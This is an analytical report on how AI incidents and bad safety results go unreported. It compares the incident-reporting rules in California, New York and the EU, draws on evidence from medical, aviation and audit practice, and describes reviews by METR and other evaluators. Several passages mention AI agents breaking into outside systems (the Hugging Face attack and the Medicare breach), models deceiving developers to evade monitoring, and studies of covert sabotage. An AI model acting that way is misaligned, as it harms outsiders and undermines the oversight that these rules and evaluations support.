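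Suppose two organisations independently list AI incidents from the same year. One has 40, the other has 30, and 12 incidents are on both lists. The second list therefore caught 12 of the first list's 40, or 30%. If it caught the same share of all incidents, its own 30 entries are 30% of the total, so the total is

40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100.

Together the lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different incidents, which leaves 42 of the estimated 100 on neither. The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the small number of incidents the lists share. If they shared nine, the estimated total would be 133, and if they shared 16, it would be 75.

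The bigger problem is that real lists are rarely independent. If both organisations read the same newspapers, a widely reported incident will probably be on both lists and an unreported one on neither. This raises the overlap and lowers the estimate of the total. In the table, the lists stay at 40 and 30 incidents and the true total stays at 100.

| Incidents on both lists | Different incidents listed | Estimated total | Estimated to be missing | Actually missing |
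|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (independent lists) | 58 | 100 | 42 | 42 |
| 20 (many shared news stories) | 50 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| 30 (second list copied from the first) | 40 | 40 | 0 | 60 |

In the last row the method suggests that the record is complete when it has missed more than half of the incidents.

AI incident databases have this problem. Allmendinger and colleagues combined three of them into 9,001 incidents, partly by matching entries that cited the same article, and they warn that such databases depend on media coverage. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 602 candidate reports about AI agents from 17 kinds of source and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. Kumar and colleagues say that the duplicates can't show how many events went undisclosed or unfound, as the overlap in a capture-recapture estimate would, because the sources overlap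 and nobody sampled them at random.

Other flaws push the estimate up. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor define incidents slightly differently, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), and the monitor groups news stories within a window of only four days. When a newspaper returns to a story months later, one incident can become several entries. The extra entries lengthen a list without adding real matches, which inflates the estimated total. We cannot assume that this error cancels the one from shared news stories.

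More lists help somewhat. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems to estimate how many deadly incidents none of them recorded, based on which systems recorded each known incident. With three lists, a known incident can fit one of seven patterns, from "only the first" to "all three", and statisticians can use these patterns to see which lists tend to include the same incidents. They still have to make an assumption about the eighth pattern, the incidents on no list. An incident that a company kept entirely secret could not appear on any list, so the estimate may leave it out however many lists there are.

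The best pair of lists would come from people who find incidents in different ways. Developers can search their own logs, and the organisations that agents break into can monitor their own servers. The Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach show that either side can find an incident first. If both sides reported everything they found to the same authority for a year, the overlap between their lists would be a much better basis for estimating the total number of incidents than the overlap between two collections of news stories. The most disruptive break-ins would still be most likely to appear on both lists, so the estimate would probably be a minimum.

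## Which reporting rules reduce under-reporting?

California has an online portal where AI developers and members of the public can confidentially report serious AI incidents. The governor's Office of Emergency Services links to it on its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. If both groups used the portal, officials could compare the two sets of reports to estimate how many incidents went unreported.

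California set up the portal under a law called SB 53. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and the EU has its Code of Practice. All three are too new for anyone to have measured whether they reduce under-reporting, so most of the evidence on what works comes from medicine, aviation and company fraud.

### What the three sets of rules require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act copies much of it. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

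| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | A summary of the framework and Model Report, where necessary | The framework, plus summaries of risk assessments and their results | As in California |
| What only officials get | The full Model Report; incident reports | Risks from internal use of models; incident reports | As in California |
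| Deadline for a first incident report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protection for staff who report | Listed as one sign of a healthy risk culture | Yes, mainly for safety staff | None |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (under the AI Act) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
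| Benefits | No required entry | No required entry | No required entry |

These reporting rules barely cover benefits. California's legislators wrote in the law's preamble that AI could bring advances in medicine and wildfire forecasting, and that policy should balance benefits against risks. But the closest the required report comes to covering benefits is an item on the model's intended uses. A developer can say that a model's benefits justify its risks, but it has no set place to do so and no standard to meet.

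Much of the information about harm goes only to officials. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers publish their risk assessments of models they use internally. Late amendments replaced this requirement with confidential summaries, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly. Both states also exempt these summaries and the incident reports from their public-records laws. The rules may therefore reduce under-reporting to governments much more than under-reporting to the public.

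### Fixed contents

When a rule specifies what a report must contain, readers can see what is missing. California's law requires every developer it covers to publish a new model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside testers and any other steps they took to follow their safety frameworks. The law doesn't specify how detailed these summaries must be.

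The European Commission's list for Model Reports is far more demanding. A developer must describe how its testers drew out the model's abilities, how scores differ between versions, and under what conditions its case for releasing the model would no longer hold. A developer that answered fully would find it hard to understate a risk by testing the wrong version or only with safeguards on, but only the AI Office would see the answers.

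STREAM is a voluntary standard for public reports, with a similar level of detail. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). It covers benchmarks (sets of tasks with a scoring method) that test chemical and biological abilities, and it includes a reporting template for developers. Many of the standard's questions address ways that a report can understate risk.

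| Way of understating a risk | What STREAM asks the developer to report |
|---|---|
| Testing only with safeguards on | Which safeguards were active during the test |
| Making little effort to draw out the ability | The elicitation techniques, in enough detail to judge them |
| Testing a different version | The exact version or versions tested |
| Setting no threshold | Which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the dangerous ability |
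| Giving no margin of error | The uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Drawing a reassuring conclusion | How the evidence supports it, what would prove it wrong, and any notable disagreements |

Developers following the standard also report how long staff had to interpret the results before release, which is useful to know because the industry often tests under time pressure. If a detail could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave it out of the public report, show it to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body so that readers don't have to take the developer's word.

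Like the AI Transparency Atlas, STREAM measures how well a report describes a test, not how good the test is. The checklist also has no entry for tests that the developer ran but left out, so a company that ran five biology tests and published only the most flattering one could still answer every question about it. Every developer report in the comparison with STREAM was weak on elicitation conditions, and nobody appears to have checked whether reports have improved since.

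Medicine has had longer to test this kind of rule. CONSORT is a checklist for articles about clinical trials, and many journals endorse it. *Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials (CONSORT) and the Completeness of Reporting of Randomised Controlled Trials*, a Cochrane review (Lucy Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012), combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Articles in endorsing journals looked more complete on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only five. Some of the difference may be because better journals are more likely to endorse the checklist.

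The results for harms are more discouraging. CONSORT gained ten recommendations on reporting harms in 2004. *Reporting of Harms Data in RCTs* (Hodkinson, Kirkham and colleagues, 2013) reviewed seven studies that had checked articles against these recommendations, and found that reporting was still inadequate. A researcher who leaves out a side effect usually faces no penalty, and a journal editor can't easily tell that anything is missing. An AI developer that used STREAM voluntarily would be in much the same position.

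*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces software that shows readers what is missing from published test results, without waiting for developers to fill in a form. It collects results from leaderboards, code repositories and developers, puts them in a common format, and marks the blank fields. In plain-language mode, for example, it replaces a missing setting with a sentence explaining that nobody documented how the model was prompted during testing.

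Reuel and colleagues checked about 102,000 results for 5,816 models to see whether they included the basic details needed to repeat the test. At least one detail was missing in 96.5% of cases. For 180 combinations of a model and a benchmark, they had results from both the developer and an outsider. The outsiders had reported 16.6% of the basic details and the developers 0.0%. These details are mostly settings, such as the maximum length of an answer. Outsiders need them to check a flattering score, but their absence doesn't show that developers were hiding harm.

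A second source for the same score would help, but 98.2% of the model and benchmark combinations had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold. Different settings may explain many of these gaps, but it is hard to tell when the settings are missing.

Evaluation Cards can do little about unpublished tests. The team limited the fields to information likely to appear in published documents, because evaluators rarely fill in forms that ask for more. Decisions made before a test, such as what would count as failure, belong in a separate registration that the card can link to, but that link was blank for every benchmark.

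### Tests registered in advance

In medicine, researchers register a trial by recording its methods and the main outcome it will measure in a public database, ideally before the first patient joins. Others can then see if the researchers never publish results or present a different outcome as the main one.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides the best-known measurement. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US institute. Researchers had to register such trials from about 2000.

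| Published | Trials | Significant benefit on the main outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 30 | 17 | 57% |
| 2000 or later | 25 | 2 | 8% |

The most natural explanation is that researchers could previously choose which outcome to call the main one after seeing the data. Kaplan and Irvin found that trials in the two periods were about equally likely to have an industry sponsor or to compare the treatment with a placebo, so neither explains the drop. But they were comparing two periods rather than running an experiment, and ordinary heart care also improved, which made it harder for a new drug to add anything. Registration probably caused a good part of the change, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

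Registration also depends on someone checking the register. For *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared the outcomes reported for 67 trials in five leading medical journals with those the researchers had specified beforehand. In 58 (87%), the article left out specified outcomes or added new ones without saying so, and the problems were serious enough that the team wrote to the journal asking for a correction. All five journals had endorsed the CONSORT reporting guidelines, and the registers were public.

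None of the AI rules requires registration. The EU Code comes closest, because developers must describe in their safety frameworks the points during a model's development at which they will run extra tests. This commits them to when they test, but they can still decide afterwards which result to emphasise. Under STREAM, a developer reports whether it registered in advance what would prove its conclusion wrong, and it can satisfy this item by answering no.

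AI developers could register tests more easily than medical researchers in one respect, because many AI tests take hours and a medical trial takes years. But developers also run far more tests, and much of this work is exploratory, so requiring them to register every test would make the important ones hard to find. It would make more sense to register only the tests that a developer plans to rely on to decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

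The register would also have to be partly confidential. If a developer published its biological test questions, they could end up in a model's training data, and a few might help an attacker. The developer could instead give the AI Office the full plan and publish only a dated list of test names. Readers could then check the system card against the list and see if results were missing, such as when a company runs five biology tests and publishes only one.

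### Publication of null and bad results

US law has required the sponsors of many drug trials to post their results on a public website since 2007, whatever the results show. The usual deadline is one year after the trial finishes collecting data on its main outcome. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of the trials, and for 64% when late postings are included.

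The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not fined anyone when DeVito and colleagues published their study. Their figures suggest that a duty to publish has some effect even without fines, but still leaves many results unreported. They don't show what sponsors would have posted without the law. Turner and colleagues found that journals reported negative antidepressant trials more accurately for newer drugs than for older ones, but several rules and habits changed in the time between the two groups of drugs.

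SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments, good or bad. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. It must also involve weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. Mythos 5's poor results in conversations about self-harm would fall outside this definition because those harms happen to one person at a time. Anthropic could have left them out of its card without breaking this part of the law.

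Developers also have to summarise only the assessments that their own frameworks call for, so a developer with a vague framework has less to summarise. The EU Code is better in this respect because it requires developers to report every result relevant to systemic risk, but only the AI Office sees those results.

California has a useful rule on redactions. A developer may remove trade secrets or details that would endanger security or the public, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can do so safely, and keep the original for five years. The EU Code lets developers remove similar material from their public summaries without explanation. Customers who see a marked gap know that the developer has something it isn't publishing, which makes it harder for a developer with a bad result to pass for one that never ran the test.

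### Deadlines for incidents

The EU Code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A developer that signs the Code has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The first report can be incomplete, but the developer notes what it doesn't yet know. It then sends an update at least every four weeks, and a final report with the root cause within 60 days of resolving the incident.

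This structure suits a company that wants to check the facts first, as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach. With a five-day deadline, the company would send a preliminary notice and correct it later. The Code also states that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which should make lawyers less nervous about early notices.

California and New York use a much narrower definition of a reportable incident:

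- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this leads to death or injury;
- one of the law's catastrophic risks happens and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this leads to death or injury;
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

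The Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach might not have been reportable under SB 53, because neither is known to have killed or injured anyone and the agents attacked outsiders in both cases. According to the Assembly's analysis, late amendments limited some categories to incidents that result in actual harm. This spares officials many minor reports, but it also excludes near misses that could warn them of something worse.

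In August 2026, OpenAI proposed broadening California's SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The Medicare breach fits that description fairly well.

OpenAI's proposal would also deal with a weakness that all three sets of rules share to some degree, which is that their deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident. California's starts when the developer discovers it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly stricter, since its 72 hours also start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. But more than half of the delay in the Medicare case came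 before OpenAI had recorded the breach, and no deadline of this kind would have shortened that part. A strict deadline might also discourage a company from looking for incidents. The EU Code partly guards against this by requiring developers to keep track of possible incidents, including through media reports, police reports and incident databases.

Drug manufacturers have a 15-day deadline, like California's, for telling the FDA about a side effect that is both serious and unexpected. *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined about 1.6 million such reports. Roughly 90% arrived on time, so companies can meet a deadline of this length. But reports were more likely to be late if the patient had died. Deaths may take longer to investigate, or companies may have been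 more reluctant to report them. The study covers only side effects that manufacturers eventually reported.

None of the three AI rules requires a developer to tell the victim, though other laws, such as those on stolen personal data, may. The reports go to the AI Office, national authorities or a state agency, and officials then decide whether to pass them on. California's emergency office is due to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether developers have filed many reports or none.

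### Protection for people who report

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, DC, and all 92 people on board died. The pilots had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing, but United had warned only its own pilots.

The US government started the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and NASA removes their names before sharing what it has learned. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and files a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

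People have filed well over a million reports, and many describe errors that nobody else would have known about. This is good evidence that protecting people who report errors leads them to share information, but weaker evidence about how much still goes unreported, because nobody knows the true number of errors. In 2007, the Associated Press reported that a separate NASA telephone survey of about 24,000 pilots had found events such as near collisions at least twice as often as other government monitoring had. NASA questioned the survey's reliability and had at first refused to release the results, partly because they might damage public confidence in airlines.

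AI laboratories could use a similar channel for near misses, but it would suit individual employees better than companies. Pilots have a strong interest in safer flying because they are on the plane when they make a mistake. A company that could escape a fine by reporting might knowingly take a risk with other people's systems and report it afterwards. Excluding deliberate violations, as the aviation scheme does, would help, but it would be hard to prove that a company had meant to take the risk.

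SB 53 protects employees who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law's reporting rules. Large developers must also let employees report anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on their reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

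These rights cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a false statement has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators removed protections for contractors from the bill before passing it. This part of SB 53 also doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist. New York's law has no whistleblower protections (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

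Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that protecting whistleblowers may not be enough to get them to report. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than the securities regulator or the auditors. But among the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

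Paying employees who report fraud seems to help. In health care, where an employee who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, and the study includes only frauds that somebody exposed, but the gap is large. None of the three AI rules offers a reward, although an AI researcher who gives up valuable shares by speaking out has more to lose than most employees.

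### Penalties for false statements

Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their safety frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. The exemption is fair to a developer whose honest estimate turns out to be wrong, but it also gives any developer a defence when its document is unclear.

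The first public allegation under SB 53 shows the difficulty. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't do. It admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the system card.

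Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Only the attorney general can sue under this law, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Whoever is right, a law that holds companies to their own promises gives them a reason to promise less, or more vaguely. The law also lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

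The EU provides a test of how developers respond to a reporting duty that carries no penalty. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using the Commission's template, but the Commission could not fine anyone for not complying until August 2026. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) looked for summaries before fines were possible. They found five to review, and four passed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. Some of the best summaries came from small open-source teams.

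Models already on the market in August 2025 have two more years to comply, but all three companies had released new ones since. The task was clearly possible, so cost is a poor excuse. Training data is a hard case, because a full summary could help copyright owners sue. Many bad safety results could also help people sue, though, and companies might likewise fail to comply with a duty to publish them if nobody enforced it.

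The Commission can now demand documents and information from developers, and can fine them for false or misleading answers. It doesn't have to announce its requests, so outsiders may not know how often it makes them.

The size of the fine matters as much as the power to impose it. Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by concealing a bad result. If it cares only about money, it will conceal the result unless the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it is more than $50 million. The table assumes a single violation and the maximum fine.

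| Rule | Maximum fine | Chance of paying needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | No chance is high enough |
| SB 53 before the late amendments | $10 million | No chance is high enough |
| RAISE Act as first signed, repeat violation | $30 million | No chance is high enough |
| EU AI Act, developer with a turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | 8.3% |

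The EU figure is 3% of $20 billion, or $600 million, and $50 million is about 8.3% of that. In California, even a developer certain to be caught would still gain $49 million. Legislators in both states cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level, according to the Assembly's analysis and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But the original fines would also have been too small to deter this developer. A state could strengthen deterrence by counting each misleading document as a separate violation, though at $1 million each it would take more than 50 violations to exceed the developer's $50 million gain.

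A developer caught hiding a result may also lose customers or face lawsuits, which could cost it far more than a state fine. But regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. If the Commission typically imposed a tenth of it, or $60 million, the chance of a fine needed to deter concealment would rise from 8.3% to 83%. For a smaller company with a turnover of $1 billion, the maximum would be only $30 million, which is less than the gain in this example, though a smaller company would probably also gain less from concealment.

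With the full EU fine and a 5% chance of being caught, the developer in the example faces an expected fine of $30 million and conceals the result. Raising the chance to 10% doubles the expected fine to $60 million, which makes publishing the better option for the developer.

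## Which audit methods reduce under-reporting?

An audit, in which an outside party examines a developer's claims using non-public information, can make hidden results more likely to be found. But an auditor who depends on the company may have an incentive not to find them. The best evidence on how to change that incentive comes from factories in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, India, ordered highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and water, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would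 typically cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years. For about half of them, chosen at random, they made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
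- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The team also ran back-checks at some factories under the usual system, without warning the auditors. At these factories, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than much lower readings.

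Under the new system, the share of false passes fell by 23 percentage points, to roughly 6%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from using more honest firms. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

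Because the first three changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the source or size of the fee, or the back-checks. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus also helped. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. If factories can still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. A well-paid auditor can still invent readings and keep the fee if nobody checks them. A regulator that adopted only one of the changes for AI audits therefore couldn't expect the same result.

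The new system made audits more truthful but did not make factories more likely to submit them. About 30% of the factories in the new system submitted no audit in either year, similar to the rate under the usual system. Better auditing might likewise make what AI developers publish more accurate without making them publish more.

### How AI audits compare

| | Gujarat, usual system | Gujarat, experiment | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
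|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The factory | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays? | The factory | A central pool | The developer, or the auditor's own donors |
| What does the auditor see? | The factory, on a date set in advance | The same | What the developer agrees to share |
| Who receives the findings? | The factory and the regulator | The same | The developer, and usually the public after redactions |
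| Who checks the auditor? | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges | Nobody on a regular basis |

Some AI audits handle payment clearly better than Gujarat's usual system does. METR, the nonprofit that has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, accepts no payment for this work, although its *Featured Research* notes that developers have given it access and computing credits.

Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first "embedded evaluator". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. If Accenture fell out with Anthropic, it could lose the joint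 business as well as the evaluation fee.

Anthropic's policy has stricter rules for the external reviewers of its Risk Reports. A reviewer can't have a financial interest in the company, and its success shouldn't depend entirely on continued work for Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic says its Long-Term Benefit Trust has also had to approve the choice of reviewers since April 2026. That makes it harder for management to pick a lenient one, but the Trust is part of Anthropic's governance.

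The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to have outside evaluators test a model for systemic risks before its release. A signatory can skip this step if the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or if it looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception is realistic while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help increase the supply.

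### Reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic may redact its public Risk Reports for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy. It promises to mark every redaction and to try to give a brief reason. An external reviewer sees almost the whole report, because the policy allows redactions to the reviewer's copy only to comply with the law or preserve the company's legal rights. The reviewer then judges whether the public redactions are reasonable and whether they hide anything relevant to the reviewer's disagreements with Anthropic.

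This full review is compulsory only if two conditions hold: the report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated AI research, and the redactions leave readers unable to judge Anthropic's conclusions. A heavily redacted report on a model that could help develop new biological weapons wouldn't require one if the model was below the research threshold. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced that any model has reached that threshold, so it seems to have arranged its reviews so far by choice. (The Trust can also request a review.)

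METR published its first review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, a pilot, in October 2025. It received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review of it, and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). In March 2026, METR reviewed the unredacted version of the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). The public version omitted five passages, and METR judged these redactions by four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons.

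The third review most clearly shows the value of access to non-public information. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that this was inaccurate. Five employees had at first given a more worrying answer, and Anthropic had gone back to them to clarify. One of them never directly answered the question.

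METR also saw the questionnaire. The most reassuring answer available was that the model had less than a 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 1%. The survey's title and wording could also encourage low answers. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use because it found the evidence in the report inadequate.

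METR expected Anthropic to correct the claim about the survey. This is good evidence that an unpaid reviewer with internal documents can find a misleading statement and get the developer to change it. But Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review. It didn't use the veto or redact anything. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, which was a useful safeguard because outsiders would at least have noticed if no review had appeared. METR says that in future it wants developers to be able to redact parts of a review but not veto it.

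METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covered the risk of AI agents intentionally causing harm inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence. According to METR (2026), each company could choose which non-public evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

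METR also investigated the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face in July 2026. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms and limits of the investigation in unusual detail.

The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. They excluded several others, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, and how OpenAI had handled its own investigation. Readers therefore get a detailed account of the agents' behaviour but can't tell from it whether OpenAI disclosed the incident properly.

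The investigators depended on OpenAI for their data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records of agents at work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and provided more, for a total of about 1,300. The investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to an agent in the records. They concluded that the agents they could study had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other auditors could use this check to test whether a company has handed over a nearly complete set of records, without relying on the company's word.

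METR had more material than its staff could read, so it gave much of the analysis to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model made errors that METR didn't catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, some of which ran on the same model. METR saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied but couldn't rule this out. Using another developer's model for part of the work would have been a sensible precaution, if OpenAI had been willing to give that model access to the records.

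OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. It allowed METR to publish 30 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private report contained more than 100. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where METR notes otherwise.

METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. But it acknowledges that it needs good relations with developers, and that it worried a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns "impacted judgment calls" about drafting and redactions, although METR stands by its findings. Gujarat's random assignment of auditors addressed this pressure, because a factory in the experiment couldn't dismiss an auditor it disliked.

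According to The Decoder, METR has called on companies to log incidents of this kind systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

### Embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Amodei wrote that the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

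In the negotiations that followed, however, both companies were still seeking strict control on October 5 over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that trade secrets would leak to rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over whole reports, only the removal of confidential information.

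On October 15, Anthropic announced three tiers of access, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrow investigation | With Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | Without approval, after redactions that the evaluator can challenge publicly |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

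METR is in the third tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto findings about risks, incidents or its own practices. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report. It is in the first tier, so Anthropic could block publication of a critical review on one of the most serious dangers.

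In November, METR published an estimate that the pace at which Anthropic was improving its models had roughly doubled in a year, based on staff interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Anthropic says this project was separate from the embedded evaluators' work and began well before it. The embedded team does not seem to have published any findings yet.

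OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. The blogger thezvi sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Task | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
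| Transluce | The quality and coverage of some of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

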